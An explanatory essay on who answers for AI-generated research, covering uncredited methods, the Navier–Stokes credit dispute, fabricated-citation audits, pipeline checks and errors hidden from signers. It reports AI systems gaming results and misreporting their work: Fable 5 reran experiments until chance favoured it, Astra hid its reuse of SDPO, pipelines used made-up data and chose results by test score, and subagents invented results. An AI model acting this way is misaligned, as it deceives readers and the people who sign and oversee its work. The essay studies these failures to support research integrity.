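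Gupta and Pruthi examined 50 AI-generated documents: 36 new proposals on topics the experts knew well, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten showcase papers from the AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier work's authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed.

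The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a score of 4 or 5, and the source authors confirmed 12 (24%). Many of the others remain unverified because the source authors could not be reached. Only two documents got a 1. Five of the 14 showcase documents were confirmed cases, a higher share than among the new proposals (seven of 36), so choosing the best examples had not removed the copied ones.

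One example from Si and colleagues was a proposed method for measuring how uncertain a language model is. It matched a 2023 paper step by step but called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The expert reviewers in the earlier study had missed this. Even competent reviewers can miss such a match, because people rating novelty tend to compare an idea with what they remember rather than search for its source.

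The study has no human-written proposals for comparison, so it cannot show that AI copies more than people do. Telling experts to expect plagiarism may also have made them too quick to see it. In four cases, the source authors lowered the score by two points or more. Even if the 50 documents were a representative sample, a confirmed rate of 24% would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 13% to 38%.

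"Plagiarism" is also a strong word for some of these cases. A close match shows that the idea was not new, but not whether the model reproduced a paper from its training data or arrived at the same method another way. In either case, the person who signs the paper should cite the earlier work and withdraw the claim to be first.

### Newer models and uncredited methods

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether newer models could invent a method as good as one that people had recently developed. The method used for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to improve on a strong existing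 method.

Fable 5's method did not improve performance. The improvement it claimed came from rerunning near-identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to.

To count as "novel" in the test, a method only had to be new to the model. A model that rediscovered SDPO would have passed, but a paper that presented the method as new to the field would have been wrong.

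For a signer, the write-ups are more worrying than the low scores. Both models described their methods at length but barely acknowledged existing work, even when their own reasoning showed they had built on it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that probably knew the SDPO paper from training, got the best score by partly reimplementing SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned SDPO, although the model had searched the starting code for that name. Someone reading the write-up would have had no reason to suspect the reuse, but could have found it by searching the workflow record for "SDPO".

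Owen and Bye used only one human method as a benchmark, so their test provides little evidence of how often AI finds new methods in general. The company Prime Intellect reached a conclusion similar to theirs from its 2026 experiments, in which agents tried to improve AI training without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best components all resembled published ones.

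In mathematics, by contrast, AI has clearly produced new results, but crediting earlier work remains a problem. After one such result, the mathematician Wood told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the literature contained very similar ideas that the AI had not credited. She said a human who knew of those ideas and left them out would be guilty of "professional malpractice".

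People can also overstate the novelty of an AI's work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then wrote each argument in a form the proof checker Lean could verify. OpenAI first said that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of the ten problems for at least ten years. Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) reports that the company later replaced this with the weaker claim that Astra had solved or made progress on long-standing open problems.

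Two of the results were the main reason for the correction, including one on how densely spheres can fill spaces with very many dimensions. The mathematician Stephen Miller said that this result relied on his 2016 paper, according to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of public statements. The sphere-packing result was still correct and new. Researchers can use Lean to confirm that a proof works, but not to find out what other mathematicians had already done.

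### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes method

A month later, OpenAI was in a dispute over the origin of an idea. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solutions can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had made their own announcement 12 hours earlier. They had proved a similar blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

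Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* gives Buckmaster's account. He and Alpöge reached their Euler result on 15 August. They used Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's approach, which, as far as Buckmaster knew, almost nobody else was using. Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He says OpenAI then heard about their progress and adopted the same method. He asked the company whether its model had trained on his Codex sessions and says he got no answer. But he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

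*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and it set agents to work on all the open ones. The official Navier–Stokes problem has two versions in which solutions stay smooth and two in which they break down under a smooth force. OpenAI gave these to separate groups of agents, so by its account the forced approach was part of the task from the start. The agents first found a blowup for the Euler equations without an outside force. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and they found the proof on 5 September.

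The company says neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was public. It recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and says it offered them a joint announcement.

OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. The next day, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way. The second statement covers only Buckmaster's prompts from those two months, a period that includes the August breakthrough.

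The two sides also disagree about how similar the methods are. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". Buckmaster disputes this. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI says it solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the two mathematicians'.

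OpenAI and Buckmaster could both have learned the approach from published work, so similar methods would not show that OpenAI used Buckmaster's drafts. The European Mathematical Society (2026) says OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found the strategy there. Different proofs would not rule out use of the drafts either, since a hint about which approach works can lead to a proof with very different details.

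A perfect literature search on 5 September would have found the published papers on forcing, but not Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof, which was still private. Finding out whether that proof influenced OpenAI's requires records of training data, prompts and conversations that outsiders cannot see. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, which could settle much more than comparing the two proofs.

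OpenAI itself says that the rumour at least prompted the effort. Even without details, a rumour that someone has solved a problem is useful because it suggests that the problem is worth spending millions of dollars on. Terence Tao, quoted by Live Science, worries that researchers may now stop sharing promising directions. That would also make novelty harder to check, because less of the relevant work would be public.

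Someone who uses a commercial model to write a paper has a similar problem. They cannot inspect the model's training data, so they cannot know whether its idea came from another customer's unpublished draft. They can say which model generated the idea and that they know of no earlier source, but they cannot guarantee that it originated with the model.

### Before writing "we are the first"

The person responsible for the claim should first describe the method without the pipeline's invented terms. For the memory paper, this might be "the agent replaces old text with a shorter version and searches that instead". They can then search for each part of the description using the vocabulary of neighbouring fields, and include work from before language models.

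They should also read the closest papers themselves and write down what differs. Searching the workflow record for the names of known methods takes a few minutes and may reveal a source that the manuscript leaves out. Someone who knows the field should also assume that earlier work exists and look for it, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did. If one paper looks very close, its authors are good people to ask, although they may be inclined to overstate the overlap with their own work.

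A signer without this knowledge can still publish the result, but should not use a novelty score to claim to be first. Any claim of novelty should be as narrow as the search behind it. For example, a person can check and stand behind the statement "We found no earlier comparison at equal computing power in these databases up to November 2026." Claiming "the first memory system based on summaries" would require knowing everything anyone has tried.

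Experts miss earlier work too. The reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues missed the source of the "resonance graph", and the people who prepared OpenAI's ten results still had to correct their announcement. An AI search can cover far more papers than any person can read, and in some fields it may already find sources that specialists would miss. No method provides certainty, so it would be unreasonable to demand it from a human signer. But people and software may miss different papers, which is a good reason to use both kinds of search.

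Experts also disagree about whether a difference matters. The European Mathematical Society called OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics. According to eChai Ventures, Tao had said before the announcement that he was not particularly interested in using enormous computing power to extend Buckmaster and Alpöge's method to Navier–Stokes. He proposed that AI companies compete to announce new mathematical insights instead of solutions.

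Neither judgment is a mistake that a better search could correct. A signer can fairly be held responsible for searching properly and crediting what they found, but not for predicting whether other researchers will think the result important. The signer can help those researchers decide by stating plainly what the paper adds to the closest earlier work.

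## Whether citations exist and support what is said

Crediting earlier work properly takes more than listing it. Suppose the invented agent-memory paper states that summaries keep the details agents need later, such as dates, and gives a reference. That citation has to pass four tests:

1. The cited work exists. A database search usually settles this.
2. Its details are right, so that the authors, title, year and identifier all belong to the same work. Software can compare them with the database record.
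3. It supports the sentence. A person or an AI system has to read the work and compare it with the claim.
4. The reference list leaves out nothing that would change the claim, such as a study in which summaries lost the dates. Finding such a study takes a new search, because the list gives no hint of what is missing.

The first two tests check whether a citation exists, and the third checks whether it supports the claim it is cited for. Existence is much easier to check by machine, and two large audits from May 2026 measured only existence.

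### How models come to invent references

Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, which favours references that look right whether or not they exist. A model trained on thousands of papers on a topic can easily produce a likely title, a well-known author and a recent year for a paper nobody wrote. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that training on human feedback can make this worse, because it penalises "I don't know" and rewards confident answers.

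Models seem to fabricate citations only when someone asks for references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an audit of 69,557 citations from ten models. When nobody asked for sources, none of 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. Topaz, who led one of the two audits, told CBS News that the trouble arises when an author states a fact and then asks an AI to find a citation for it (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*).

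Authors may also give a model a partial description of a real paper and ask for a formatted reference, as the NeurIPS conference suggested to Fortune (2026). The model then fills in whatever is missing. Something similar may explain a case that Naddaf and Quill describe in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, in which a dental journal cited the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac for a paper he did not recognise. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

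How often models invent references depends heavily on the model and the topic. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 that found rates between 19.9% and 91.4%, while *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a study that found a rate of only 0.6% on topics with a broad scientific consensus. In the ten-model audit, keeping only citations that at least three models gave raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. This filter would probably favour famous papers, because those are the ones several models can reproduce. Research pipelines mostly avoid inventing references by searching first and citing what they find.

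### What the two audits counted

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. The papers dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 and contained 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the PubMed database.

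Their software fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference in the paper. It discarded mismatches caused by parsing errors, and a language model then removed those that looked like formatting differences, such as a shortened title. The software searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classified a reference as fabricated if it was missing from all four, and as an ordinary error if it appeared under a different identifier. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without knowing how the software had classified them. Based on their checks, 91% of the references it classified as fabricated were in fact fabricated. The team did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed.

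The system found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. References and papers are different units, and the main figures use both:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 (3.5 per 10,000) | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 (21.8 per 10,000) | 51.3 in the last quarter |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 (36.1 per 10,000) | 56.9 |

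The share of papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold. The number of fabricated references rose faster because affected papers came to contain more of them. CBS News reported more than 4,000 affected papers, but that figure counts fabricated references.

According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fake citations at the time of the audit. Many of these papers were probably only months old by then, so the figure may exaggerate how slow publishers are. Even so, readers could not rely on a correction notice to warn them.

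Zhao and colleagues looked up the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint servers. Because some real references always fail to match, for example when the databases don't cover the source, Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happened before language models came into wide use and treated the later excess as invented. They did not try to decide which individual references were invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 1.91% on the social science server SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming these trends continued to December, they estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025.

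The two audits' estimates for PubMed Central differ widely. In the Lancet audit, Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so their figure for late 2025 comes to about 0.013% of references, roughly a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate. Much of the gap probably arises because an invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so Topaz and colleagues could find it only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound, but it could be too high if authors have also begun citing more real works that the databases miss.

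Both audits found the sharpest rise from about mid-2024. In an interview by 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, Topaz attributes the timing to the 100 to 200 days that biomedical papers take to reach publication. That delay can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues found much the same timing on preprint servers, where papers appear within days. They suggest that the later rise may have come from AI search tools and research assistants that find and insert citations automatically. Neither audit proves that AI caused the rise, although Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in fields with more AI-assisted writing.

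They also found that most of the growth came from papers in which a small share of the references failed to match, rather than from a few papers full of invented references. This makes it less likely that arXiv's one-year ban could remove most invented references by catching a small number of people. Solo authors and small teams had higher rates than large teams, perhaps because fewer people read the manuscript.

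Existing checks stopped few non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained in the published versions.

### False alarms

Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem in the Lancet audit. He gave no rate for them, but a checker that wrongly flagged 0.1% of real references would raise about 97,000 false alerts over 97.1 million references. Even if it also caught all 4,046 fabricated references, only 4% of its alerts would be correct. The Lancet system needed many filters because, to reach 91% precision, it had to keep false alerts below four per million references.

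The same checker's alerts would be correct much more often where invented references are more common. At Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv, about four in five alerts would be correct if the checker missed no invented references.

False alerts from a citation checker hardly matter to a single author. If the checker wrongly flags 0.1% of references, about one in twenty papers with 50 references will get a false alert, which the author can clear by looking up one reference. But with about 1,000 manuscripts a day and 30 references in each, the same error rate would give arXiv's moderators around 30 false alerts daily, each a possible accusation against an honest author. A tool that is reliable enough for checking one's own draft may therefore be too unreliable to trigger a penalty unless a person confirms the result.

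### How two pipelines check references

AutoResearchClaw, the 23-stage pipeline that Liu and colleagues built, tries to look up a reference by its DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) in Crossref, by similar title in OpenAlex, by arXiv number and, as a last resort, in Semantic Scholar. A language model then judges whether the work is relevant and labels it verified, suspicious or hallucinated. The pipeline removes references labelled hallucinated.

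Liu and colleagues list the citation check as the final stage, three stages after the last human checkpoint. A person can therefore approve a manuscript whose reference list later changes. Removing a reference also leaves behind the sentence it was meant to support. In an audit of 20 of the pipeline's papers, they found a few places where a citation had disappeared but the surrounding text had not changed. A signer would need to decide whether each such sentence is still justified. Liu and colleagues report no accuracy figure for the citation check, and their experiment without verification tested for invented results, not invented references.

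PaperOrchestra, the writing pipeline from Song and colleagues, checks references before it drafts the text. One model finds candidate papers through Google Search, and the system looks for each in Semantic Scholar. The title found there must be more than 70% similar to the candidate's, and a matching year counts in its favor. The record must also have an abstract and a date before a set cutoff. The writing agent may cite only papers that pass, and it takes their details from Semantic Scholar, which should prevent most errors in names and dates.

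Requiring an abstract may also help a checker reject invented works. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these listed in Google Scholar simply because other papers had cited them. Such an entry could pass a check that looks only for a listed title, but it is unlikely to have an abstract.

But Song and colleagues also instruct the writing agent to cite at least 90% of the papers in its pool. They reasonably want to avoid thin literature reviews, but the rule encourages the agent to cite papers that don't really fit anywhere. The agent also receives abstracts rather than full papers, so it may miss results reported only in the body.

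Both pipelines leave out works they should cite. Song and colleagues used a language model to mark the works that each original human paper had to cite, such as its datasets and the methods it compared itself with, then checked whether PaperOrchestra's reference lists included them. PaperOrchestra found 54% to 65% of these works and missed five or six per paper on average. An AutoResearchClaw paper in the audit cited only two works. Omissions don't necessarily change a paper's claims, but readers have little reason to trust a paper's comparisons if it doesn't cite the main competing methods.

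### A real source that contradicts the sentence

Suppose the sentence about dates cites a 2025 paper called "Compressed Memory for Dialogue Agents". (This paper is invented too, but in the example it exists.) According to its abstract, agents with summaries are about as accurate at answering questions as agents with full transcripts, and cost much less to run. But a table near the end, which breaks the results down by type of question, shows that accuracy on questions about dates fell from 80% with transcripts to 55% with summaries.

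The citation would pass every existence test, since its DOI works, its title and authors match the database, and it has an abstract and a suitable date. It would also pass AutoResearchClaw's relevance check, because it studies the right topic. Yet it contradicts the sentence, and anyone who read the table would notice within minutes. The author has to change the sentence rather than delete the reference, because deleting it would omit the study that most clearly undermines the paper's claim.

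Zhao and colleagues think citations that misrepresent real works are more common than invented ones, but they do not estimate how common. Mohammad Hosseini, one of the researchers who proposed AI guarantors, calls the Lancet audit "low-hanging fruit" in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). He thinks inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are the bigger problem and says "we are far from being able to even detect them".

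The nearest figure comes from Topaz, who told 林 that a systematic review had found errors in about a quarter of references in medical papers. The errors ranged from minor slips to misreported findings, and the figure does not separate AI-drafted papers from others. It suggests that careless citation was common among human authors, so a fair test of AI pipelines would compare their papers with human ones.

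AI judges have not filled this gap. Song and colleagues had GPT-5 score the "citation practices" of papers in two conference formats, and PaperOrchestra's papers scored slightly higher than the human originals in both. But GPT-5's overall scores for literature reviews had a correlation of only 0.28 with human judgments, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's had a correlation of 0.09. The citation scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the cited works support the text. A better test would have people check a random sample of citations against their sources, without knowing whether a person or a pipeline wrote each citing sentence.

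### How much checking a signer owes

Topaz began his audit after being embarrassed by a fabricated reference. He told 林 that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked all the citations because he knew that models invent them. An editor still questioned one, and he learned that the chatbot had inserted a source that did not exist.

It is unclear from his account whether the tool added the reference before he checked, in which case he overlooked it, or afterwards, when his check could not have caught it. Either way, comparing the reference lists before and after each AI edit would have revealed the new entry. Software can do this in a few seconds, so "I checked the citations" is a weak defence if the author then let an AI tool edit the manuscript again.

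It seems fair to expect signers to check that every reference in the final version exists and that its details are correct. Software can do most of this, so a person only needs to look up the references that the software can't verify. An author who does this and still misses one convincing fabricated reference has been unlucky rather than careless.

Checking whether sources support the claims takes far more time. At ten minutes per source, checking the 47 or so references in a typical PaperOrchestra paper would take nearly eight hours. A more reasonable minimum is to read the relevant parts of every source that the argument depends on. Papers in Song and colleagues' benchmark had about 14 essential references each, which would take a little over two hours at the same speed. Signers can also delete background references that nobody on the team has read, although PaperOrchestra's 90% rule discourages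 such deletions. For omissions, signers can reasonably be expected only to search properly for contrary evidence.

Editors and integrity researchers disagree about what journals should do when a paper contains invented references. The former editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara argue in a commentary on the Lancet audit that journals should retract such papers, partly to make authors more careful. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health told Retraction Watch that the response depends on the role the citation plays in supporting the results. Topaz agrees, and favours correction when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings, because he believes many are honest mistakes. In his audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, but one paper had 18 among the 30 that the team checked.

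Automatic retraction would deter carelessness, but it would have treated Topaz's own mistake the same way as that paper's if the editor had not caught it. Resnik's approach is fairer, and it also applies to real sources. The memory paper's claim about dates matters to its conclusion, so supporting it with a study that found the opposite is a more serious fault than an invented reference in a background paragraph.

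## Whether the people who sign can find the errors

Anyone who opens a cited source can see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. An error in the experiments can be harder to find, because the manuscript may contain nothing that conflicts with it. The postdoc in the memory example could not have found the unfair baseline by rereading the paper. Some errors show up only in the workflow record or when somebody repeats the work.

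### Four failures that a manuscript can hide

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, looked for four failures that also occur in human research:

- poor benchmark choice, which means testing a method on problems that make it look good
- data leakage, in which information from the test data (set aside to measure the final result) influences the method beforehand
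- misused metrics, which means reporting whichever measure of success is most flattering
- selection after the fact, a form of run selection that uses results on the test data to choose what to report

Luo and colleagues ran two open-source pipelines, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, on a task they had invented. In the task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects rows of coloured shapes. One such rule accepts only rows with exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. Because the task was new, the pipelines could not have been trained on it, and Luo and colleagues knew how well a legitimate method could do.

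For the leakage test, they randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, which limits a method without leakage to about 80% or 70% accuracy. For the selection test, they took five finished experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst results in development had the best test score. They then recorded which experiment the pipeline picked to report. The detailed counts below come from an earlier version of the study, which Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) released under the same title.

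| Failure | Agent Laboratory | AI Scientist, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | Took the first four of 20 listed benchmarks in 82% of runs, whatever their difficulty | Made 47% of its choices from the easiest group if it could see earlier best scores, 18% if it could not |
| Data leakage | None found, but 2 of 20 runs used a subset of the data or made-up data | None found, but 5 of 20 runs used a subset or made-up data |
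| Misused metrics | Reported one measure or both, depending largely on which came first in the instructions | Ignored both of the specified measures in 40% of runs |
| Selection after the fact | Picked the experiment that was worst in development in 10% of trials, up from 1% before the reversal | Picked it in 49% of trials, up from 0% |

The changes to the data would mislead readers most. Neither Agent Laboratory paper mentioned them, and some of the AI Scientist's papers didn't either. Four of the AI Scientist's runs reported at least 97% accuracy where a valid method could have reached only 70% or 80%, which would look like an excellent result to a reader who didn't know the limit.

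The selection problem comes from the design of the pipelines. The component that chooses which experiment to report has access to the test scores, so it tends to choose experiments with high scores. A developer could fix this by hiding the test scores until the choice is final. The AI Scientist's code in this study came from o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, so better models may already have reduced some of the other failures.

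### Auditing with and without the workflow record

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect such failures, adding undisclosed changes to the data as a fifth category. The auditor was a language model with separate instructions for each category. Half of the examples contained the failure, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time with only the paper and 81.5% with the logs and code as well. In the 2025 version, which had four categories, the figures were 51.4% and 74.0%, so the benefit of adding the logs and code grew slightly between versions.

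The earlier version also gives results for each failure. With only the paper, the auditor found 32% of the cases of selection after the fact and wrongly flagged 25% of the clean projects, barely better than chance. With the record, it found 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. This makes sense because the evidence of selection is in the runs the paper leaves out.

An experienced human reviewer might find more in a manuscript than this auditor did, but Luo and colleagues did not test any. The auditor also had an easier job than a signer would. Its instructions described the failure to look for, and Luo and colleagues created all the examples of leakage and misused metrics by altering sound projects. Errors that nobody has thought to describe are probably harder to find, even with the full record.

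As with citation checkers, false alarms become a bigger problem when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 papers contain a failure, and the auditor makes mistakes equally often on flawed and sound papers. At 81.5% accuracy, it would flag about 8 flawed papers and about 17 sound ones. A journal that rejected every flagged paper would reject about twice as many sound papers as flawed ones.

An auditor also needs a complete record. Without the missing configuration file, an audit of the memory paper's logs might have found nothing wrong.

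### Invented numbers and meaningless ones

Software can rule out most numbers that no experiment produced. AutoResearchClaw, the 23-stage pipeline, keeps a list of every value that its experiments measured. It fills in the paper's tables from this list and checks each number in the text against it after drafting. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the system rejects the whole document. Elsewhere, it replaces an unmatched number with a visible placeholder. The writing agent can read the list but cannot change it.

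Liu and colleagues tested what each component of the pipeline contributed by removing components and running it without human input on the ten topics from their trial of seven intervention modes. They kept the best of three runs for each topic. With all components in place, 3 of the 10 papers reached the acceptance score. Without the number check, 5 did, but 3 of those 5 contained values that did not appear in any measurement record.

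With only ten topics, the rise from three acceptances to five could be chance. But the scoring clearly failed to screen out invented results. Removing the number check lowered the mean score only from 5.62 to 5.48, while removing the debates between agents lowered it to 4.25. Someone judging the components by these scores alone would have kept the debates and might have dropped the number check.

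The number check can also pass a paper whose experiment failed, as it did for the topic labelled T10. The topic was cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the existing data. The pipeline was supposed to compare ways of doing this when the sample is small. Without human input, it tested eight methods and wrote a complete paper, but all eight had a bias of exactly zero, so the experiment had failed to tell them apart. The paper still passed the number check because the zeros were real measurements.

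With human guidance, the pipeline produced a usable paper on the same topic. People instructed it to check that the methods produced different outcomes and that the slowest one would fit the time budget, and to claim no more than the logged results supported. The new paper reported real differences between the methods and stated its limitations.

Someone who knew the subject would probably have noticed within a minute that a results table contained eight zeros. The memory paper is more dangerous because its unfair comparison produced believable results.

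### Faults that experts found by reading

Early AI-written papers often had faults that anyone could see. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 test of Sakana's AI Scientist by Beel, Kan and Baumgart. Coding errors caused 5 of the 12 proposed experiments to fail, and 4 of the 7 resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Some papers also had incomplete sections and missing or misplaced figures. These would have warned a reader that something had gone wrong, but newer pipelines remove most such signs.

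*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers. After months on the same questions, they knew much more about them than ordinary reviewers would, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

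The agent delegated some of the work to subagents. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in the logs where a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had been told to double-check the subagents' work and caught all five, so none reached the final draft. The logs may contain other false reports that both the agent and the researchers missed. Even so, this is encouraging evidence that one agent can catch another's false reports when instructed to check them.

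The reviewers rejected both papers anyway, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The lower-scoring paper was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none of them helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, a reviewer of the paper, called this "a huge leap". The conclusion would not follow even if every number in the paper were correct. A careful reader can find this kind of error without logs, because the evidence and the conclusion are both in the paper.

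The agent's own AI reviewer had also objected that a negative result for six hand-designed statistics proves little about others. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agent responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. A signer who read these reviews would have been warned, if they knew the subject well enough to tell which objections were fatal.

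Two papers are a small sample, and both came from a model that newer ones outperform. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with the later GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures.

### How much reviewers miss

Journal reviewers have rarely spent months on the exact question a paper addresses. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) summarises controlled trials in which researchers inserted errors or weaknesses into manuscripts. Reviewers found only a quarter to a third of these flaws, and training helped little.

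If each reviewer found 30% of the errors independently, three reviewers would find about two thirds between them. Real reviewers would probably find fewer, because they tend to notice the same obvious errors. These trials tested people who had only the manuscript and limited time, so a paper's authors ought to find more. But when agents did the work, the people who sign may know little more about it than a reviewer does.

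AI reviewers can help, but adding more of them helps less when they make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine model judges shared so many mistakes that the panel was worth about two independent votes. If finding errors works the same way, nine AI reviewers that each find 30% of the errors would together find about half of them, compared with 96% if the reviewers were independent. Models from different companies may share fewer mistakes, so Gusev and Bernal Neira had models from OpenAI and Anthropic check each other's work.

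*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes an experiment called BadScientist, in which agents wrote fabricated papers without running any experiments and AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. Some of the AI reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave the paper a score high enough for acceptance, so a signer who looks only at the score could miss a warning in the comments.

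AI checkers do better when they have access to the work itself. In another study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, automated checkers with execution logs found nearly all the failed runs that researchers had planted, but fewer of the mismatches between the paper and the code. This result supports Luo and colleagues' case for the workflow record, but also suggests that somebody should compare the method section with the code directly.

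### Why people stop looking

People tend to monitor a system less closely once it seems reliable, which researchers call automation complacency. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with AI coding agents. In its preliminary interviews, one user described checking an agent's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

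In the main experiment, 36 people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, had a mistake that made the automatic checks fail on two others, and had a silent defect on the last two, meaning it was wrong but still passed the checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and could not guarantee correct code.

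The programmers fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. People spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect, although some of that time presumably went on fixing it.

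A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the exact rates are unreliable.

Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second. Seeing the results of their first three tasks before the second half may have helped, but so may practice.

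These were short coding tasks, and a scientist whose name will be on a paper has more to lose from a mistake. But the people who sign a paper also have far more to check. A manuscript from a modern pipeline has already passed automatic checks on its format, citations and perhaps numbers, but it can still contain errors, just as code with a silent defect can pass its tests.

*Automating the practice of science* describes a related "paradox of automation", in which people have to step in less often as a system improves, but their contribution matters more when they do. For example, if a pipeline made a serious error in one paper out of fifty, its signer would approve many good papers in a row before reaching a bad one, and would probably be paying little attention by then.

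Since people can feel confident without having checked much, signers would do better to rely on specific tests that could prove the paper wrong. In the memory example, the postdoc could have had the pipeline run the full-transcript method twice, once with each method's settings, and compare the results. If one run had clearly beaten the other, she would have known that the original comparison was unfair, even without seeing the configuration file. This kind of test takes some computing time, but it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert through a long manuscript.

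### What a computer-checked proof settles

In mathematics, software can do much of the checking that people do badly. In the proof checker Lean, a person or a model writes the proof as code, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. If the proof passes and relies on no unproved assumptions, the formal statement is correct unless the checker has a bug.

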